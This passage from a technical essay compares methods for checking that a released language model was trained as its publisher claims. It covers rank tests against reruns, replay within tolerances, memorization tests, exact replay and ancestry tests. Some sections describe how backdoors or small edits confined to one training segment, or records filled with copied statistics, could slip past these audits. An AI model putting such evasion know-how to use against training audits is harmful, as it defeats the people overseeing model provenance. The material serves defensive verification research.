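4. For every pair among the m + 1 models (the reruns and the release), measure the loss barrier and the functional distance.
5. Give each model two scores: its mean barrier to the other models and its mean functional distance from them.
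6. Rank the models on each score and note where the release comes.

The checker should choose the text, the grid of blends and the measure of functional distance before looking at any results. Someone who tries five kinds of text and reports only the most striking result will wrongly flag far more releases than the calculation below implies.

Suppose the checker trains three reruns and measures these barriers, in nats:

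| | Release | Rerun 1 | Rerun 2 | Rerun 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | – | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.170 |
| Rerun 1 | 0.16 | – | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.140 |
| Rerun 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | – | 0.13 | 0.143 |
| Rerun 3 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.147 |

The release has the highest mean barrier, and the three highest barriers all involve it. This is only weak evidence against the release, because if all four models were trained as claimed, the release would still have the highest mean a quarter of the time.

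### How often an honest release ranks first

The general result assumes only that the models are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any set of results. This assumption holds if the release and the reruns are separate draws from the same process, which starts at the shared checkpoint and adds the same kind of training noise.

The scoring treats every model alike. If the models are exchangeable, each one is therefore equally likely to have the highest score. Exactly one of them does (the checker can break ties at random), so the m + 1 equal probabilities add up to 1, and

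probability that an honest release ranks first = 1/(m + 1)

With eight reruns, the false alarm rate is 1/9, or about 11 percent. A rate of 5 percent takes 19 reruns, and 1 percent takes 99. These rates don't depend on the shape of the loss surface, the size of the barriers or whether the models share a basin.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the same reasoning to test instead whether two models started from unrelated random weights. They shuffle the hidden units of one model T times and rank the real pair's similarity among those of the shuffled pairs, so their probabilities also come in steps of 1/(T + 1). Shuffling takes almost no compute, but a shuffled copy can't replace an honest rerun because it represents a model with an unrelated start.

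A large margin doesn't improve on 1/(m + 1) unless the checker makes further assumptions. The fine-tuned BERT models show why. If 12 percent of honest runs end in a minority basin, the chance that a release lands there while all eight reruns land in the majority basin is

0.12 × 0.88⁸ = 0.043

About 4 percent of honest releases would then be separated from every rerun by a high barrier. These cases are part of the 11 percent, so the rank calculation already allows for them. A checker who treated the size of the gap as extra proof would misjudge these honest releases.

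Using both scores also raises the false alarm rate. If the checker flags a release that ranks first on either the barrier or functional distance, up to 2/9 of honest releases, or 22 percent, will fail with eight reruns. The checker can avoid this by adding each model's two ranks and ranking the totals. This treats every model alike, so the rate returns to 1/(m + 1).

In the earlier example of 1,000 releases with ten edited, the test with eight reruns would flag 110 honest models. With 99 reruns, it would flag about ten. Even if it also caught every edited model, only about half of the flagged releases would be edited. Ranking first among 100 models is therefore a reason to investigate a release further, but not proof that it was edited.

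The number of edited models the test would catch is harder to estimate. The test can detect an edit only if the edit raises the release's score by more than the ordinary variation between runs, and the bounds on small edits suggest that many wouldn't. If an edit has no effect on the scores, the edited release still ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1), as often as an unedited one. More reruns lower the false alarm rate but don't make such an edit easier to detect.

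### Is the release really exchangeable with the reruns?

The weak point of this procedure is that the reruns probably all come from the checker's machines, while the release comes from the publisher's. In the jailbreak study, the published model differed more from each rerun on harmless prompts than the reruns did from each other. With only two reruns, this happens by chance a third of the time, but a difference in hardware or software would cause it every time.

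Giving each rerun its own random data order makes the checker less likely to mistake a hardware difference for an edit. The release's order is then one more random draw, and the effect of data order will probably outweigh that of hardware. Copying the publisher's order would bring the models closer together and make smaller edits easier to see. But only rounding would then separate an unedited release from the reruns, and the release could stand out because it alone has the publisher's kind of rounding. The checker could also spread the reruns over several types of GPU.

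The publisher's data order has to be random, however, and Choi and colleagues propose a way to guarantee this. The publisher computes the seed from a small number of its choosing and a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the data changes. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order. Altering one example produces an entirely different order, so the publisher can't design the data and its order together.

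Ordinary release practices can also violate the assumption. A publisher may train several models and release the best. The OLMo 2 developers released averages of several runs, and an average lies nearer the middle of the group than any single run does. An averaged model would tend to rank last rather than first, which could hide an edit. The checker would have to repeat the whole release process for each rerun, including the selection or averaging, which multiplies the compute required.

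### The cost

If each rerun starts after a fraction b of training, m reruns take m(1 − b) times as much compute as the original run. The table gives the total in units of one full run.

| Training before the branch | 8 reruns (11% false alarms) | 19 reruns (5%) | 99 reruns (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.8 | 18.4 | 96.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 15.2 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| 98% | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.0 |

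Rerunning Speck and Shepard's small GPT-2 model 99 times from their branch point would take about 40 days on one machine like theirs. A research group could do that, but nobody will pay to repeat a frontier model's pretraining 96 times to check one release.

Measuring the barriers takes little compute for a few models but a lot for many. Nine models form 36 pairs, and 19 blends per pair make 684 loss measurements. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs and need 94,050 measurements. If each measurement uses half a million tokens, as Speck and Shepard's did, and running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, the larger test takes as much compute as six or seven of their training runs, and the smaller one takes about a twentieth of a run. Measuring functional distance takes less compute because the checker runs each model once and compares the stored outputs.

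No published experiment appears to have tried this procedure, or any barrier test, on an edited release and a set of honest reruns. Speck and Shepard came closest, but they compared altered models only with exact twins. A useful first experiment would train 20 honest GPT-2 models from one early checkpoint, make several kinds of edited models, and place each edited model in turn among 19 honest ones. If an edit ranks first in about 5 percent of trials, the test detects it no better than chance, whereas a rate of 80 percent would make it a good candidate for the test.

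### Short reruns and the barrier

The bottom row of the cost table looks attractive. If the publisher has saved many checkpoints, the checker could go further and replay only the short segment from one checkpoint to the next, then compare the result with the checkpoint the publisher reports for that point.

The barrier is least useful here because copies that branch late are almost always connected, and they barely have time to move apart over a few hundred steps. A tampered segment and an honest replay of it would probably be connected too. The checker can therefore run either many comparisons that hardly ever give a high barrier, or a few in which a high barrier is possible but honest runs differ a great deal. This is less of a problem for functional distance, because copies with no barrier between them can still give measurably different answers.

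Weight distance, by contrast, works best over short segments. Jia and colleagues measured how far a replay ended from the original, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. They used the publisher's starting weights and data order, so only noise from hardware and software separated the runs. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the fraction was 0.955 after a full run of 200 epochs, meaning the replay ended nearly as far from the original as an unrelated network would. After a single step, the largest error was only 0.001. Settings that force repeatable operations reduced the full-run figure to 0.569, but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

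Jia and colleagues built their proof-of-learning scheme on this contrast. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples were used between them. For each epoch, the verifier replays the training segments with the largest weight changes and accepts a segment if the replay ends within a fixed tolerance of the saved checkpoint. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest error in honest replays and smaller than the distance between unrelated networks. Saving a checkpoint about once an epoch, as many developers already do, kept these two quantities far enough apart to set such a tolerance.

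The verifier also has to check the starting weights, because a trainer could claim that a finished model's weights were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues compare the starting weights with the distribution that the software should have drawn them from. On average, ResNet-20 failed this comparison after seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one.

### What a tolerance lets through

Any tolerance that accepts the noise in an honest training run also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning by outside contractors, warns that small shifts within the tolerance can add up. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that checks based on weight distance are not robust, citing several studies in which researchers forged training records.

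In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested replay on three types of small network with up to 500,000 weights. For the image classifier, whose GPU operations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance that the weights moved during a segment. At 0.84, a replay can miss the reported end point by most of that distance and still pass. One segment that the trainer had only partly computed passed, with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

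Replaying a random sample saves work, but the savings depend on how much of the run is false. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays k of them, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the whole record, then

probability that the record passes ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

With ten replays, a record with 10 percent of its segments fabricated passes at most 35 percent of the time, and one with 30 percent fabricated passes at most 3 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates of 31 to 49 percent and 2 to 4 percent in these two cases. The 49 percent rate exceeds the 35 percent limit mainly because, by chance, unusually many of the samples for the image classifier contained no fabricated segment. The verifier needs 29 replays to catch at least 95 percent of the records with 10 percent of their segments fabricated.

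If an edit is confined to one segment, such as a backdoor that the trainer adds in a short burst, the formula gives ten replays only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of catching it, depending on the length of the run. The image classifier's run had 83 segments, so a 95 percent chance of including the edited segment would take 79 replays, almost the whole run.

Checking a submission's ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Most of that went to a full reference run, which the verifier used to set the tolerance and to train a detector of unusual gradients. The detector recognized some kinds of tampering but did barely better than chance on records that the trainer had filled with copied statistics.

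A checker who is worried about changes to the finished weights should always replay the last segment instead of leaving its selection to chance. The checker must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the released weights. Otherwise a publisher could document one run and release another. Comparing hashes is enough to confirm this, although Nguyen and colleagues did not implement it.

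### Checking which data a model has just seen

Choi and colleagues found a way to test every segment without replaying it. A language model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on comparable new text, and the advantage fades with further training. They define memorization of a passage as

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

If the publisher's record is true, memorization of each stretch of data should jump at the next checkpoint after it. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 18 checkpoints and in published Pythia models. A 1 percent sample of the data was enough to show it. The checker measures the loss on four such samples per segment, and running a model on data takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the test takes 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3 percent, of the compute used for training.

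The same measurements limit how much of the claimed data the publisher can have skipped. The tester finds the change in memorization that 10 percent of the held-out passages fall below. If the publisher had skipped all the claimed data, about 10 percent of that data would fall below the same value. If only 2 percent does, the publisher skipped at most 2/10, or 20 percent, of the claimed data.

One of their experiments shows why the barrier needs caution as a test, since models on a line of blends can have normal loss even though no training produced them. They trained a GPT-2 model up to the fifth checkpoint, then faked the later checkpoints by blending the fifth with a final model. They chose the mixing fractions so that the validation loss of the fake checkpoints followed the same curve as in real training. Their memorization test still exposed the fakes because the expected pattern was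 missing.

The memorization test can't detect data that the publisher added without disclosing it, because the checker doesn't know which passages to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to a single segment. The test detected neither addition, but the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and replaying it gave a clearly different result. They warn that their methods can't detect small additions, such as a backdoor, or small changes to the weights. The methods also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training text in advance.

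### Exact replay

If a replay can match the original bit for bit, the checker doesn't need a tolerance or a set of reruns to estimate the noise, and can detect even the smallest edit.

Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across three types of GPU. The trainer computes in higher precision than the final weights need and rounds after each operation. Two GPUs usually round to the same number, but occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log in close cases. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per training step, but the runs diverged without those corrections.

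Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as in the unmodified setup, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The size of the log is a greater obstacle. Fine-tuning GPT-2 produced about 20 megabytes of log per step of 512 tokens. Speck and Shepard's steps had 512 times as many tokens. If the log grew in proportion, it would be about 10 gigabytes per step, or nearly 100 terabytes for one small model.

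When the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two can search for the first checkpoint where they disagree. Each keeps a hash of every checkpoint. They compare hashes for the middle checkpoint, then for the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons. *Verde* (2025) continues the search inside the disputed step until it reaches a single operation, which a referee can recompute.

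*Verde* also needs no rounding log, because its software performs every operation in the same order on every machine. This made training a Llama model with a billion weights about 60 percent slower on one type of GPU. Donaghy and colleagues used the same approach to build a model with a public checkpoint every 100 steps, and an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card can replay a step. The software is proprietary, so a sceptic has to trust it or write a replacement.

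*ReplayAudit* has the auditor use the same environment as the trainer, which avoids the need for special arithmetic. It considered whole-number arithmetic, which would give the same result on any hardware, but found that the numbers inside a transformer overflowed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour, and reports little extra work for the trainer on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

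The barrier is therefore useful mainly for releases whose publishers haven't prepared for exact replay.

### Tests of ancestry

A checker may also want to confirm that the release descends from the checkpoint the publisher names, and the tests by Zhu and colleagues are well suited to this. Training keeps hidden units in roughly their original places, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model usually resembles unit 17 of its parent more than it resembles the parent's other units. If two models started from unrelated random weights, unit 17 of one could best match any unit of the other.

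Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had started from its parent's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens. A publisher could defeat the basic test by reordering the units, so the researchers also developed a version that first matches units by their activations. This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still works after the units are reordered or even after whole layers are retrained.

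An independence test is useful for confirming the branch point before the checker spends money on reruns. It can't show what happened after that point, so it can't distinguish an edited release from an honest one. Both descend from the named checkpoint, and both would pass.

Similarity between two models also doesn't show which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this with a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent has two children whose updates are equally long and at right angles. The directions from the parent to its two children then have a cosine of 0, while the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. This rule correctly ordered 95.3 percent of parent–child comparisons among 176 language models.

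| What the checker wants to know | Suitable check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the release unusual among honest reruns? | Rank by barrier and functional distance | Needs many reruns and misses small edits |
| Did the recipe produce this segment, apart from noise? | Replay with a tolerance | Accepts changes as small as the noise |
| Did the model train on the listed data? | Memorization test | Can't detect unlisted data |
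| Did the recipe produce exactly these weights? | Exact replay | The publisher has to prepare for it |
| Does the release descend from the named model? | Independence test | Edited and honest versions both pass |

### Checking Pythia against its documentation

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported a comparison of published models with their documentation that used little more than the saved checkpoints. They wanted versions of Pythia-160M that differed from the original only in their starting weights, and three published variants were described that way.

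At step 0, the variants' weights were as far from the original's as unrelated random weights should be. At step 1 they were identical to the original's, so something had evidently reset them. To confirm that the finished models came from these reset weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the rows of the vocabulary table that belong to no real token. No text uses these rows, so training shrinks them through weight decay but doesn't change their direction. In all three finished variants, these rows still pointed in the same direction as at step 1, to within a few parts in a billion.

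The reset left a gradient from the discarded weights in Adam's running averages, so the first saved update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's. These accidental reruns therefore began with a larger disturbance than rounding alone would have caused.

Early checkpoints can also reveal differences in data order. A rare token's embedding row gets no gradient until the token appears in a batch, so the set of unchanged rows depends on the data seen so far. Another group of variants should have had the same data orders as certain other models in the collection, but their sets of unchanged rows didn't match.

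Tang and colleagues then retrained the original model twice, with the same starting weights, data order and nominal settings. One rerun used a newer version of the training software and behaved quite differently from the other models because its learning rate followed a different schedule. In the old version, the learning rate reached its minimum around step 115,000 and stayed there, but in the new version it kept falling until step 143,000, so the learning rate summed over the run was about 6 percent higher. The documentation didn't mention this difference. Tang and colleagues found it because the unused rows had shrunk too much.

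This kind of mistake harms the rank test more than noise does, because eight reruns with the newer software would share the error and could easily resemble each other more than they resemble the release. The release would then rank first, and the checker would wrongly accuse a publisher who had only documented the training poorly. It would be sensible to compare the unused rows of the release and the reruns before measuring any barriers.

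An even simpler check, comparing checkpoint hashes, exposed a problem in a larger Pythia model. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, required every checkpoint to have a different hash. It found that some checkpoints of the standard Pythia-2.8B were byte-for-byte copies of checkpoints from the version trained on deduplicated data. Nothing suggests this was deliberate, but a checker who started from one of those files would have been testing the wrong model. Comparing hashes takes minutes, so it should come before any retraining.
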